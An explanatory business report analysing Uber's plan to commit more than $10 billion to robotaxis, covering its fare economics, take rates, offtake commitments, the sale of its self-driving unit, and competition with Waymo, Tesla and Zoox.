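# Uber's plan to invest more than $10 billion in robotaxis

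## How did Uber's business work before robotaxis?

Uber Technologies is an American company that runs an app for ordering rides, meals, groceries and freight. At the end of 2025 it had more than 200 million monthly users and handled over 40 million trips a day, including deliveries, according to its fourth-quarter results (Uber, 2026). It built that business on cars owned by other people, mostly the drivers. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported in *Uber commits $10bn to robotaxis in strategy shift* that Uber was moving away from that approach. It was on track to invest more than $10 billion over several years in robotaxis and the companies that develop them, provided its partners met agreed conditions. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers and can drive itself, within set limits, with nobody at the wheel.

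### Where a fare goes

A rider enters a destination, and the app quotes a price before the rider books. Uber's software bases the price on the expected time and distance, the traffic, the number of people requesting rides and the number of drivers nearby. It calculates the driver's pay separately, based partly on how far the driver has to travel to the pickup. Uber therefore keeps more of a $20 ride when the driver is around the corner than when the driver is ten minutes away, according to Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026). In Uber's early years, drivers received a fixed percentage of the fare, at times as much as 90%, according to *Unpacking Uber Lyfts Take Rates July 2025 Update* (2025), a paper from the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers. Now that fares and driver pay are calculated separately, Uber's share of a single trip can be well above or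 below its average.

*Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026), by the American consumer group Consumer Reports, compared passengers' and drivers' receipts for the same trips. Volunteers in Portland, Oregon, ordered rides, and the app matched them with drivers who had agreed to take part. On six Uber trips with one driver, Mohamed Drissi, passengers paid about $126 in fares, excluding tips. Drissi received $66.73 and Uber $58.41. City and airport fees came to another $16.66. The figures only add up if those fees were charged on top of the $126, which makes the riders' full bill about $142. Uber passes such fees on and says it keeps none of them.

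Uber also has to pay for insurance out of its $58.41, because American states require it to carry commercial coverage while a passenger is in the car. Ismail (2026), in *20% of Your Uber Fare Actually Goes to Insurance Alone*, reported an estimate from Gridwise, a firm that analyses gig-work data, that insurance takes 21% of the average US fare on Uber and its rival Lyft. The share varies widely by state, and Uber's own figures for December 2025 include 14% in Colorado, 15% in Texas and 31% in California. At the national average, insurance would take about $26 of Drissi's six fares and leave Uber with about $32, or a quarter of the total, to cover software, customer support, marketing and profit.

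That estimate is rough, partly because Portland's insurance costs may differ from the average. Uber also objects that the test put riders and drivers within a few feet of each other, which cut the drivers' pickup pay and inflated Uber's share. The short pickups did raise Uber's share, but probably not by much, because a separate analysis of Oregon trip data found Uber taking 44% of what riders paid, compared with 46% on Drissi's trips. Princeton's Workers' Algorithm Observatory did that analysis for Consumer Reports, which commissioned it.

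### Gross bookings and the take rate

Gross bookings are the total customers pay through Uber's app, before Uber pays drivers, couriers and merchants. In 2025, gross bookings were $193.5 billion, of which Uber reported $52.0 billion as its own revenue. Revenue divided by gross bookings is the take rate, which Uber now calls "revenue margin" in its filings.

Uber's rides business, which it calls Mobility, had revenue of $8.2 billion on bookings of $27.4 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a take rate (revenue as a share of bookings) of 29.9%. The take rate for the whole company, including delivery and freight, was 26.5%. The Financial Times reports a rise from about 23% at the end of 2020 to 30% at the end of 2025, but those figures are for rides only. The 2020 figure is slightly high. Uber gave 21.7% for rides in the final quarter of that year, and 23% is closer to the rate in the quarter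 before.

A good part of the increase came from an accounting change, though the newspaper attributed it to Uber squeezing more out of its drivers. In March 2022 Uber changed its business model in Britain and began to count most payments to drivers there as a cost, instead of subtracting them before arriving at revenue. A £20 ride on which the driver earned £15 had previously added £5 to revenue. After the change it added £20 to revenue and £15 to costs, so Uber still earned £5. The reported take rate on rides rose from 20.1% in late 2021 to 27.8% in late 2022, but Uber calculated that it would have been 19.8% without the British change.

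A further change in Britain in 2026 moved driver payments back out of revenue. According to Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), this lowered the rides margin by about four percentage points but didn't affect the underlying economics. If British accounting was still adding roughly four points at the end of 2025, it accounts for about half of the eight-point rise since late 2020. The other half seems to come from a wider gap between what riders pay and what drivers get, perhaps with some shift in the mix of countries. Part of that gap went to insurers. Uber says its US insurance cost per trip rose by more than 50% over the few years to early 2025.

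Insurance also explains most of the difference between Uber's figures and its critics'. Uber says its US take rate is "around 20%" after subtracting insurance, and it told the Financial Times that the figure was below 20% after also subtracting other incentives. Outside researchers don't subtract insurance. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School analyzed about 50,000 trips by three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa. He found that the gap between fares and driver pay had been widening since 2019, and faster since 2022, according to The Rideshare Guy, a newsletter for drivers. He calculates that Uber's share now exceeds half the fare in many cities. Three drivers are a small sample for a national claim, but the direction matches the other outside estimates.

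| Take rate | What it covers | Insurance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.9% | Rides worldwide, last quarter of 2025 | Included | Uber |
| 26.5% | Whole company, last quarter of 2025 | Included | Uber |
| Around 20% | US rides | Taken out | Uber |
| 43% to 49.5% | Uber and Lyft fares in spring 2026 tests | Included | Consumer Reports |

Uber's 20% and Gridwise's 21% for insurance add up to 41%, not far below the bottom of the Consumer Reports range, so the two sides mostly disagree about whose cost the insurance is. Uber argues that states require the insurance and that it buys it on drivers' behalf. Sherman calls leaving it out "very misleading", since insurance is an ordinary cost of running a ride business. NELP's *Unpacking Uber and Lyfts Predatory Take Rates May 2025* (2025) describes one driver's statement on which Uber listed its own share as 17% and the driver's as 45%, and assigned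 the remaining 38% to neither. Uber had already removed its own expenses from the 17%, but the driver still had to cover fuel, maintenance and depreciation out of the 45%. Both measures have their uses, but Uber's share without insurance is not comparable to a driver's share before costs.

### A car company without cars

Analysts call Uber "asset-light", meaning that it runs the marketplace while others own the cars. Drivers buy, finance, fuel and maintain their cars, and bear the loss as the cars fall in value. When demand is weak, Uber pays nothing for the cars that sit idle.

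Uber's operations generated $10.1 billion of cash in 2025, and it spent $336 million on property and equipment, less than 0.2% of gross bookings. That left free cash flow of $9.8 billion, the money available for acquisitions, debt, share buybacks or new ventures. Ride-hailing ties up capital at Uber mainly to pay for accidents: at the end of 2025 the company had set aside $12.5 billion for insurance claims and held $1.9 billion of property and equipment.

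The drawback of relying on drivers is that Uber can't order them to work. It depends on millions of people choosing to log on, and it has to price rides so that enough of them do. An operator can send out a robotaxi whenever it wants, but somebody has to buy the car before it can earn any fares.

### What a robotaxi is, and who supplies one

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle that drives itself, and a robotaxi is an AV that carries paying passengers. The driving system works only within limits its developer sets, usually a defined part of a city and tolerable weather. During the winter storms of January 2026, Uber removed the AVs from its network in Austin, Atlanta and Dallas at its partners' request, and human drivers took the trips.

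Many robotaxi services begin with a safety operator, a person in the car who watches the road and can take over if the software makes a mistake. The car may steer itself for the whole journey, and the passenger may notice little difference from a driverless ride, but the company still pays an operator and the service is not yet fully driverless. A driverless car has nobody aboard to correct the software. Remote staff can often help a car that has stopped because its software can't determine how to proceed, but they are poorly placed to correct a misjudgement at speed. Companies announce "launches" of both kinds of service, so a launch alone is weak evidence of how far the technology has advanced.

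Putting a robotaxi on the road takes several kinds of company. An AV developer, such as Nuro, Wayve or Waymo, makes the self-driving software and usually designs the sensors and computers it needs. A carmaker builds the vehicle. A fleet partner owns, charges, cleans or maintains the cars, and a ride-hailing app finds the passengers, sets the price and takes the payment. In the arrangement Uber helped broker in July 2025, Nuro supplies the self-driving system, the electric-car maker Lucid supplies the car, and Uber supplies the passengers.

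Some firms do several of these jobs themselves. Tesla builds the car, writes the software and runs its own app. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sells rides through its own app in San Francisco and through Uber in Austin and Atlanta. Zoox, owned by Amazon, has partnered with Uber but intends to run its own app in every market where its vehicles operate.

In Uber's *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026), chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi argued that wide deployment would take more than a self-driving system. It would also need permissive regulation, affordable vehicles in volume, competent work on the ground, and a network that keeps cars busy when demand swings. Uber sells that network, so it has an interest in this view, but the division of labour it describes is real and changes who receives the fare. Drissi's $66.73 paid for his time, car, fuel and upkeep. With no driver, the same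 share of the fare has to pay an AV developer, the vehicle's owner and whoever charges and cleans it. As of April 2026, Uber had not disclosed what share of an autonomous trip's fare it would receive.

### Uber's own self-driving unit

Uber once planned to develop its own self-driving cars. It set up a self-driving operation in Pittsburgh in 2015, later named the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), and tested cars on public roads with safety operators aboard. One of those cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator was looking at a phone. The investigators also faulted Uber for poor safety procedures and for failing to supervise its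 operators. Uber suspended testing for months and resumed it on a much smaller scale.

Uber sold its self-driving unit, ATG, less than three years after the crash. By late 2020 the pandemic had halved Uber's ride bookings from a year earlier, and the company lost $6.8 billion that year. The buyer was Aurora Innovation, another AV developer, which paid in its own shares in a deal that the Financial Times values at $4 billion. The sale closed in January 2021. On Uber's *Q4 2020 Earnings Call* (2021), management described the year's disposals as shedding "non-core operations" to concentrate on rides and delivery. ATG contributed to Uber's losses but was not the main cause. In the final quarter of 2020 it lost $72 million before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items, compared with $454 million for the company as a whole.

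From then on Uber looked for other companies' robotaxis to put on its app. In late 2022 Motional, another AV developer, began carrying Uber riders in Las Vegas under a ten-year agreement. Uber's later arrangements with Waymo were broadly similar. The developer provided the technology and Uber provided the customers, so Uber could operate without owning many assets.

When Uber sold ATG, it was losing money on almost everything except rides. It made its first annual operating profit in 2023, after more than $30 billion of accumulated operating losses. Free cash flow rose from minus $743 million in 2021 to $6.9 billion in 2024 and $9.8 billion in 2025. That cash came from a business that owned hardly any cars, and it gave Uber billions of dollars to commit when it returned to self-driving.

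## What does the $10 billion consist of?

The Financial Times added up Uber's deals in April 2026 and put its robotaxi plan at more than $10 billion. Uber gave its own figure, also more than $10 billion, in August. The two accounts group the money differently, and neither lists the deals one by one.

### The newspaper's calculation

On 15 April 2026 the Financial Times reported that Uber was on track to invest more than $2.5 billion in equity stakes in other companies and to spend over $7.5 billion on robotaxi fleets. It calculated both figures from analysts' estimates and information from people familiar with the deals. Reuters could not immediately verify the report or get a comment from Uber, according to The Business Standard's *Uber commits $10 billion to robotaxis in strategy shift*.

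That headline, like the original one, describes Uber as "committing" the money, which is too strong. The agreed investments and purchases go ahead only if Uber's partners reach milestones, such as deploying a certain number of cars, so Uber may never spend part of the $10 billion. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, more carefully described the equity part as "potentially" over $2.5 billion.

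According to S&P Global's *Mapping Uber Robotaxi Technology Advancements* (2026), Uber's deal with the electric-car maker Rivian starts at $300 million and 10,000 cars, and Uber's investment could reach $1.25 billion by 2031, with a larger order of cars, if Rivian meets certain conditions. The $950 million that depends on those conditions is more than a third of the newspaper's entire estimate for equity stakes. The newspaper did not specify whether it counted $300 million or $1.25 billion.

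The Financial Times also noted that the total exceeds Uber's 2025 free cash flow of $9.8 billion. But the total covers several years of possible spending, so this doesn't mean that Uber plans to spend more than it generates.

The $7.5 billion was the newspaper's estimate for all of Uber's robotaxi fleets. People often attribute the whole sum to the carmaker Lucid, an understandable mistake because Lucid announced the day before the article appeared that Uber had raised its total investment to $500 million and would buy at least 35,000 cars. The newspaper put the likely cost of those cars at "at least $2bn".

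The price per car confirms this. If 35,000 Lucids cost $7.5 billion, each would cost about $214,000. On Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Khosrowshahi said the car could cost $70,000 to $80,000, but didn't specify whether that included Nuro's sensors and computers. At that price, the Lucid order would cost $2.45 billion to $2.8 billion, about a third of the $7.5 billion, leaving roughly $5 billion for other fleets.

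### Uber's own figure

Uber said on 5 August 2026, with its second-quarter results, that it expected "to commit over $10 billion of capital over the coming years" across equity investments, infrastructure and vehicle offtake commitments (promises to buy cars or to have others buy them). The wording means that the total could include agreements Uber had not yet signed.

Finance chief Balaji Krishnamurthy told analysts that the $10 billion covered several years and that Uber had already announced most of the investments over the previous year or so. The August figure therefore consists largely of deals that the newspaper could have counted in April, and adding the two totals would count the same money twice. Because both probably include many of the same deals, their agreement is only modest evidence that either is right. Uber's statement does confirm the order of magnitude, which had previously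 rested on outside estimates.

Uber's statement doesn't confirm the newspaper's split, because Uber gave no amount for any of its three categories and the newspaper's two categories don't list infrastructure separately. If Uber's stakes cost $2.5 billion and its depots and chargers cost another $1 billion, a total of exactly $10 billion would leave $6.5 billion for cars. But Uber said "over" $10 billion, so it could also be planning to spend the full $7.5 billion on cars, which would bring the total in this example to $11 billion.

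### Stakes in developers and support on the ground

Krishnamurthy divided the spending into two groups when Justin Post, a Bank of America analyst, asked how it would affect Uber's profits. The first is investment in AV developers. Uber typically buys shares in them, with milestones attached. In return, Krishnamurthy said, Uber gets a clearer view of their plans, and priority when they are ready to put cars into commercial service.

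A developer also gains a well-known investor, which can help it raise money elsewhere. Uber said its partners had raised $2.50 from other investors for every dollar Uber had invested so far. If that ratio held for the whole $2.5 billion in the newspaper's estimate, other investors would put in $6.25 billion. That money would go to the developers, which need it for engineers and testing, and not toward buying Uber's robotaxi fleet. The ratio also doesn't show how much the developers would have raised without Uber. The chipmaker Nvidia, for example, invested alongside Uber in the developers Wayve and Waabi, but it sells technology for autonomous vehicles and had its own reasons to back them.

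The second group is what Krishnamurthy called using Uber's balance sheet "selectively" to get robotaxi services started. His examples were support for fleet operations, for property, and for carmakers that need commitments from Uber. The property would include depots for charging and cleaning the cars. Uber could support a partner by lending money or guaranteeing an order, for example, instead of buying assets itself. A guarantee costs little cash unless Uber has to honor it.

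These two groups don't correspond exactly to the newspaper's two figures, so the $2.5 billion and $7.5 billion shouldn't be read as the costs of Krishnamurthy's first and second groups. Uber's $500 million investment in Lucid is an equity stake, but Lucid is a carmaker, not an AV developer. Rivian is building both the car and the software.

The $10 billion may also include the cost of AV Labs, an Uber team that is putting hundreds of sensor-equipped cars on the road to collect driving data for Uber's partners. Uber describes the team's work as part of a "data and infrastructure layer", but did not say whether the $10 billion covers it.

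Stakes and cars also affect Uber's accounts differently. Shares can gain or lose value every quarter. Uber already holds investments that it valued at $12.5 billion in mid-2026, many of them outside self-driving. Revaluing its stakes added a net $1.6 billion to its pre-tax profit in the second quarter. In the third quarter, the stakes produced a pre-tax loss of $476 million, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). A robotaxi normally loses value as it ages, and its owner has to recover the price from fares. Krishnamurthy did not estimate the effect of the $10 billion on profits but promised to do so closer to deployment.

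### How an offtake commitment differs from a purchase

Under an offtake commitment, a buyer promises, before buying any cars, that it or other companies it brings in will take a set number over an agreed period. Such contracts are common in mining and energy, where lenders often want signed customers before they finance a mine or a power station. A carmaker faces a similar problem with robotaxis, because it must pay for tooling and production before it knows how many cars fleets will want.

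Suppose Uber promises a carmaker that it will find buyers for 1,000 robotaxis at $75,000 each, or $75 million in total. If fleet partners buy all 1,000, Uber pays nothing for the cars. If they buy only 800, what Uber owes for the other 200, worth $15 million, depends on the contract. Under "take-or-pay" terms, it would have to pay for those 200 even if it had no use for them. Under softer terms, it might pay a smaller penalty or cancel the rest of the order.

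The same commitment could therefore cost Uber anything between zero and $75 million. Uber did not explain in August whether its $10 billion counts such promises at the full price of the cars or only at the amount Uber expects to pay. If it counts the full price, the total is closer to a maximum exposure, much of which fleet partners might take over, than to a forecast of Uber's own spending.

It is also unclear how much of Uber's offtake is take-or-pay. The best public hint is Khosrowshahi's description of Uber's Lucid order as "a big order with kind of guaranteed volume". He was responding to Post, who had asked whether Lucid could deliver on its commitments, given recent news about the company. His description could mean a take-or-pay contract or a weaker promise, and he did not say what Uber would owe if it took fewer cars.

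Take-or-pay terms protect the carmaker if Uber changes its mind, while milestones protect Uber if the technology arrives late or not at all. One contract can contain both, with Uber's duty to pay starting only after its partners have met the milestones. Without seeing the contracts, an outsider can't tell how much of the planned fleet spending Uber could still avoid.

### Whose 120,000 cars?

In August, Uber also wrote that partners had "committed approximately 120,000 vehicles to the Uber network over the coming years". Many reports described this as a purchase or deployment by Uber. TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026), for example, merges three figures that Uber had given separately. Uber hoped to have AVs running in 15 cities by the end of 2026, up from seven in August. It gave no such deadline for the 120,000 vehicles or the $10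 billion, and it did not present the $10 billion as the price of the vehicles.

Taken literally, Uber's sentence means that other companies have agreed to make 120,000 cars available to its riders. Those cars could belong to a developer, a fleet partner, an investor or Uber itself. On the call, however, Krishnamurthy spoke of 120,000 vehicle commitments "that we are looking to deliver" and gave "a lot of" them as an example of Uber's balance-sheet support. The headlines therefore had some basis. Uber seems to be financially backing a large part of the 120,000, though it can back an order without paying for all the cars in it.

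The deals reported by April 2026 account for some of the 120,000 cars. Lucid's 35,000, Rivian's first 10,000 and a planned 25,000 with Waabi's software total 70,000. If Uber counts all three in full, another 50,000 must come from other partners or from extensions of these orders. The 25,000 Waabi cars were not yet firm in April, when Waabi and Uber were still finalising a deal with a carmaker to equip them.

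$10 billion would not be enough to buy all 120,000 cars and also pay for depots, chargers and stakes in developers. At $75,000 each, Khosrowshahi's price for a Lucid, the cars would cost $9 billion. That would leave $1 billion for everything else, and the newspaper put the stakes alone at more than $2.5 billion.

| Average price per car | Cost of 120,000 cars | Cost with $2.5 billion of stakes |
|---|---|---|
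| $57,000 | $6.8 billion | $9.3 billion |
| $62,500 | $7.5 billion | $10.0 billion |
| $70,000 | $8.4 billion | $10.9 billion |
| $75,000 | $9.0 billion | $11.5 billion |
| $80,000 | $9.6 billion | $12.1 billion |

The $57,000 per Lucid in the first row assumes an order of exactly $2 billion, the newspaper's minimum. Uber could buy every car and the stakes for $10 billion only if the cars averaged $62,500 or less, and at $62,500 it would have nothing left for infrastructure. These figures make it unlikely that Uber will pay for the whole fleet, but it is possible. Khosrowshahi said that Rivian's car would have "a very affordable bill of materials", so it may be cheaper than Lucid's, and "over $10 billion" could mean $11 billion or $12 billion.

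In August, Uber said it was looking at ways to bring in external investors, and Krishnamurthy said it was working with outside financial firms so that Uber would not provide all the money itself. The Financial Times had reported that Uber was underwriting "tens of thousands" of robotaxis and expected fleet managers, institutional investors and private lenders to help finance them.

How much others will pay depends on what Uber's money covers. If Uber spent all $7.5 billion on cars at $75,000 each, it could buy 100,000, and others would have to pay $1.5 billion for the remaining 20,000. They would have to pay more if Uber covered only part of the price of each car or spent some of the $7.5 billion on depots.

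### The November results

When Uber reported its third-quarter results on 4 November 2026, Khosrowshahi said he expected about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on Uber by the end of the year and set a new target of more than 2,000 for 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). Krishnamurthy said Uber would apply demanding criteria to its investments in self-driving, as it does in its main businesses. Neither ABC Bourse nor secwatch.observer, which summarised Uber's regulatory filing, reported a new total, a split or a revised schedule for the $10 billion, so the August figure appears to be the latest.

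Judging by the new targets, most of the spending on cars will probably come after 2027, unless deployment runs far ahead of plan. Even if Uber bought 2,000 robotaxis at $75,000 each, they would cost $150 million, or 2% of the $7.5 billion that the newspaper assigned to fleets. That figure would be lower because Uber won't own all of the cars on its app, though deposits and cars bought before their launch would raise it. Uber could pay for the stakes sooner, because a developer can reach some milestones while its fleet is still small.

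## Why is Uber spending the money, and do robotaxi companies need Uber?

Uber is spending the money mainly because a company that owns robotaxis can sell rides without Uber. A driver with one car has no practical way to find passengers across a city, so drivers rely on Uber or a rival, and no single driver is big enough to bargain over terms. A company with thousands of robotaxis can run its own app and keep the whole fare. If riders start opening that app first, Uber loses their trips and has less to offer the next robotaxi company deciding whether to work with it.

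Uber's shares fell almost 23% in the six months to mid-April 2026. The Financial Times attributed the fall largely to fears that a few AV developers would displace Uber's marketplace, though fuel costs and worries about consumer demand also contributed. Walter Piecyk, an analyst at LightShed Partners, told the newspaper that progress at Waymo and Tesla had hurt the stock. Uber needs to secure a supply of robotaxis because the biggest operators may choose not to provide them. In February Khosrowshahi told investors that the company was putting up its own capital "to guarantee supply".

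Uber may also need robotaxis where it can't find enough drivers. In *Uber Earnings*, an analysis for the research firm Morningstar, Szumski (2026) points to driver shortages outside the United States, caused partly by high fuel prices. If they continue, he argues, Uber may have to adopt AVs faster than it would like and make less profit on each trip. He calls the shortages a new concern, so they can't explain deals Uber signed in 2025.

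### Waymo, Tesla and Zoox

Waymo is the leading robotaxi operator in the United States. In early November 2026, it had roughly 4,000 vehicles and provided more than 500,000 trips a week in 14 cities, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). The fleet figure is probably about right, because Waymo had recently recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis over a software problem, according to AutoTechInsight's *Uber and Waymo end robo-taxi partnership in Phoenix*. The Financial Times reported in April that Waymo aimed to provide a million paid rides a week across 17 cities by the end of the year. If the actual number of weekly trips was not much above 500,000, Waymo was about halfway to that goal with two months left.

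Waymo's parent, Alphabet, can also afford to wait for it to make money. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's results, but its Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and other ventures, had operating losses of $2.15 billion in the first half of 2024. Waymo probably accounted for most of that, according to CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis coming to Austin and Atlanta next year via Uber app*. The division's losses in those six months were close to the $2.5 billion that Uber may invest in other companies over several years.

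Tesla is trying to turn the driver-assistance software in its customers' cars, which steers and brakes while a person watches the road, into a system that needs no driver. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo has called this route a "false summit", without naming Tesla. A false summit looks like the top of a mountain until the climber reaches it and sees the rest. The phrase suggests that software can perform very well under supervision and still be far from safe without it. Waymo has an interest in disparaging a competitor's method. If the method works, Tesla could find riders for its robotaxis through its own app. Khosrowshahi has said that talks between Uber and Tesla fizzled because Tesla wanted to "build it alone".

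Of the three, only Amazon's Zoox was still adding Uber as a sales channel in 2026. They announced a partnership in March, and on Uber's August call Khosrowshahi said Zoox had just received approval to expand its service and would join Uber in Las Vegas by the end of the year. Zoox is keeping its own app, so it is treating Uber as an extra source of riders.

### How much business has Uber lost?

Uber handled 4.1 billion trips in the third quarter of 2026, secwatch.observer reported, or more than 300 million a week. That was about 600 trips for each Waymo trip. Khosrowshahi made a similar comparison in August, when he told analysts that AVs accounted for less than 0.5% of Uber's volume. But Uber's count includes meals delivered in countries where Waymo has no cars, and it is weak evidence of what happens to Uber in a city where robotaxis are common.

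In February 2026, Waymo had about 16% of the ride-hailing market in San Francisco and Uber had 62%, according to figures from the data company Yipit published by the Financial Times. Across all the US areas it served, Waymo's share was around 7%. JPMorgan forecasts that Waymo will have more than 7% of the whole US market by 2030. That would be a much larger business, because Waymo didn't operate in most of the country in February.

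In August, Uber reported that its "category share" in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix was higher than a year earlier, both across each city and inside the zones where robotaxis operate. It published no percentages and did not define the category. The claim is compatible with Yipit's numbers, because Uber and Waymo can both gain share if Lyft and smaller services lose it. Lyft and the smaller services had a combined share of about 22% in San Francisco in February.

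Uber had also been cutting prices to pass on savings from lower insurance costs. Los Angeles and San Francisco were among the American markets where its prices fell most, and its trips there grew faster than in the rest of the country. Lower prices may therefore explain some of Uber's gain in share, and it might have to keep prices low as Waymo adds cars. A consumer survey by the investment bank William Blair (2026) also found that Uber still led the American market in the second quarter, though it could lead nationally while losing share in a few cities.

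Most of Uber's American business is outside the places where robotaxis operate today. Krishnamurthy said in August that the 20 largest cities bring in only 30% of US gross bookings and 25% of US profits. If competitors took half of Uber's bookings in those cities, Uber would lose 15% of its US gross bookings. It would still have several years to find other suppliers, unless robotaxis spread to the suburbs much faster than they have so far.

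### Uber's case for a shared app

Uber expects many AV developers to survive, and compares them with the makers of AI models. A few years ago many people expected a single model to win, but there are now several leading ones, along with free models that anyone can download, and software companies choose among them for each task. Uber expects AV developers to differ in the same way, with some better suited to certain cities, vehicles or conditions. Uber argues that riders won't want a separate app for each developer, so an app that combines them becomes more useful as their number grows.

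Demand for rides varies with the time of day. Suppose a city's riders want 1,000 trips an hour on Friday evening and 200 an hour before dawn, and a robotaxi can complete two trips an hour. A company that uses only robotaxis needs 500 of them on Friday evening, but 400 sit idle before dawn. If it buys only 100, they stay busy all night, but the company turns away four in five riders on Friday evening. Uber could keep the 100 robotaxis working, except when they need charging, and send human drivers on the other 800 trips. Uber (2025) calls this combination of drivers and AVs in one marketplace a "hybrid future".

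Human drivers help Uber meet extra demand during large events. More than eight million tourists took Uber rides in the host cities of the 2026 World Cup. Extra drivers can log on for a month and then stop, whereas a robotaxi company would have to buy cars for the tournament or move them from elsewhere. Drivers also cover trips that begin or end outside a robotaxi's permitted zone, and they take over in bad weather, as they did during the storms of January 2026.

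The argument is strongest while robotaxis are expensive. Keeping spare $75,000 cars for busy times like Friday evening costs a lot, but if the price fell by half, a developer could afford more of them and would need Uber's drivers less. The developer could also spread demand more evenly by raising prices at busy times and lowering them at quiet ones, as Uber does.

Uber concludes from all this that robotaxis will be busier on its app than elsewhere. Khosrowshahi said in August that AVs on Uber "often" complete from the mid-20s to the low 30s of trips per day. As a rough comparison, Waymo's 500,000 weekly trips across 4,000 cars come to about 18 per car per day.

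Much of the gap could come from how the two figures count cars. Waymo's 4,000 probably include some that were charging, under repair or still being tested. If only about 2,900 carried passengers on a typical day, they would have averaged 25 trips each, which is in Uber's range. Khosrowshahi also said "often", so an unknown number of results were worse, and he didn't say which partners or cities he meant. Short downtown trips would raise the number of trips per car without adding much in fares. The comparison therefore gives Uber's claim only a little support.

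Even if Uber keeps cars busier, a developer has to weigh the extra trips against Uber's share of the fares. Neel Mehta, a partner at the investment firm G2 Capital, told the Financial Times that Uber's pitch "makes sense" and that the question is whether the economics remain attractive "after Uber takes its cut". If Uber kept 20% of each fare, a car would need 25% more trips on Uber to bring in as much fare revenue for its owner as it would on the owner's own app. If Uber kept 30%, the car would need 43% more.

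With a baseline of 18 trips a day, those thresholds are 22.5 and just under 26. Most of the range Khosrowshahi gave would exceed both, if his figure and Waymo's were comparable. The calculation leaves out the cost of running and advertising an owner's own app, which would favour Uber, and the cost of power and wear on the extra trips, which would count against it.

A developer can also offer rides through both its own app and Uber's, and pay Uber only for the trips Uber brings. Almost any such trip is worth taking if the car would otherwise be parked. Uber expects this to become common, as it is in travel, where hotels sell rooms on their own websites and also pay booking sites to fill the rest. The arrangement would suit Uber less than the developer, which could keep its cars for its own customers on Friday evenings, when Uber is shortest of cars.

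### AV Labs

Uber is also trying to improve its partners' technology through AV Labs, its data-collection team. Explaining the reasoning on Uber's August call, Khosrowshahi said developers including Waymo and Nuro had for years written explicit rules for their cars, of the form "if this happens, do that". He said they are now replacing those rules with end-to-end models, which learn to drive from enormous amounts of recorded data.

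Such a model has to learn from rare events as well as ordinary traffic, and collecting enough rare events takes a lot of driving, which each developer normally does separately. The AV Labs cars carry sensors as good as a robotaxi's, and Uber says they can record millions of miles a month. The team picks out and labels the situations that matter for ride-hailing, which might include stopping for a passenger on a crowded street. It collects more kinds of sensor data than any one partner is likely to need, so that several can train on the same recordings.

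Uber's data should help small developers most, because Waymo already has thousands of robotaxis collecting their own. How much it will help is uncertain, because a recording shows what happened when another person or system was driving, and a partner still has to find out how its own software would behave on the same street. In August Uber described the quantity and variety of the data but did not report how much any partner's system had improved.

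AV Labs fits the rest of Uber's strategy. Uber's argument depends on there being several good developers, and Uber is funding AV Labs and making investments to bring that about.

### Why wouldn't developers sell directly?

Nick Jones, an analyst at BNP Paribas, told the Financial Times that the medium-term problem for Uber's investors is "why this industry doesn't ultimately go direct to consumer". Uber's comparison with AI doesn't resolve this concern, because, as Uber notes, companies that make AI models sell them directly as well as through other firms' products. If AVs follow the same pattern, the best developers will each have a strong app of their own, and Uber will depend more on those without one.

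AI models are also much easier to replace than robotaxis. A software company can often switch models by changing a few lines of code, while changing robotaxi suppliers means new cars and permits, and sometimes new depots. Uber accepts that AVs are physical and regulated, and argues that this makes its help with charging, insurance and local officials more valuable. That is true for a small developer entering a new city, but a company that has already opened in a dozen cities has learned to do much of that work or knows whom to hire.

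In August, Khosrowshahi also compared Uber to Google. He said other companies' AI products reached the public before Google's, but Google still became a winner because of its brand and distribution, and people now do more Google searches than a year ago. However, Google makes its own AI models, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and has to get self-driving technology from companies that may also compete with it.

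Uber's bargaining power also depends on how many good developers there are. If two developers have equally good robotaxis in a city, Uber can offer its riders to whichever accepts the lower share of the fare, but a company with the only working driverless service can demand better terms or leave. When an analyst asked about Waymo, Khosrowshahi said Uber wanted to avoid depending on one partner and had time to develop others, to create "a competitive playing field with attractive commercials". Much of the $10 billion can be explained as spending to give Uber alternatives to Waymo.

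Szumski thinks partnerships in which others own the cars are the best arrangement for Uber. But Waymo tends to enter new American cities alone, which he believes increases the risk that Uber will have to finance robotaxis and keep them on its own balance sheet.

### The Waymo partnership in Austin and Atlanta

Waymo once sued Uber, alleging that Uber's former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, had conspired with a former Google engineer, Anthony Levandowski, to steal self-driving technology. The companies settled for $245 million in 2018, during the trial. Five years later, Waymo (2023) announced that it would put a set number of its cars on Uber in Phoenix, where Waymo also had its own app.

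In September 2024, Uber and Waymo agreed to work more closely in Austin and Atlanta, where riders would be able to book a Waymo only through Uber. Uber would dispatch, clean and repair the cars, while Waymo would operate the driving system and handle roadside help and rider support, according to Bloomberg's *Uber, Waymo Expand Driverless Rides to Austin, Atlanta* (2024). The fleet was to grow to "hundreds over time". The service opened in Austin on 4 March 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, and in Atlanta that June.

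A rider there can't specifically order a Waymo. Uber and Waymo said in their joint announcement that anyone requesting one of four ordinary services, such as UberX, might be matched with a Waymo if the trip qualified. For Uber, this is how the hybrid network is meant to work, since a rider gets a car whether or not a robotaxi is free. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called it "a little bit of a crapshoot" in November 2026, because riders didn't know whether a Waymo would come. She said customers increasingly wanted a consistent service from one app, especially those who had used Waymo's own app in San Francisco or elsewhere.

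Mawakana gave no figures for that demand, and Waymo would gain from selling rides directly regardless of what riders preferred. She also said Waymo partnered with Uber in the early days "because we didn't have the scale". That suggests a developer needs Uber most when it has too few cars to offer a reliable service and less as its fleet grows.

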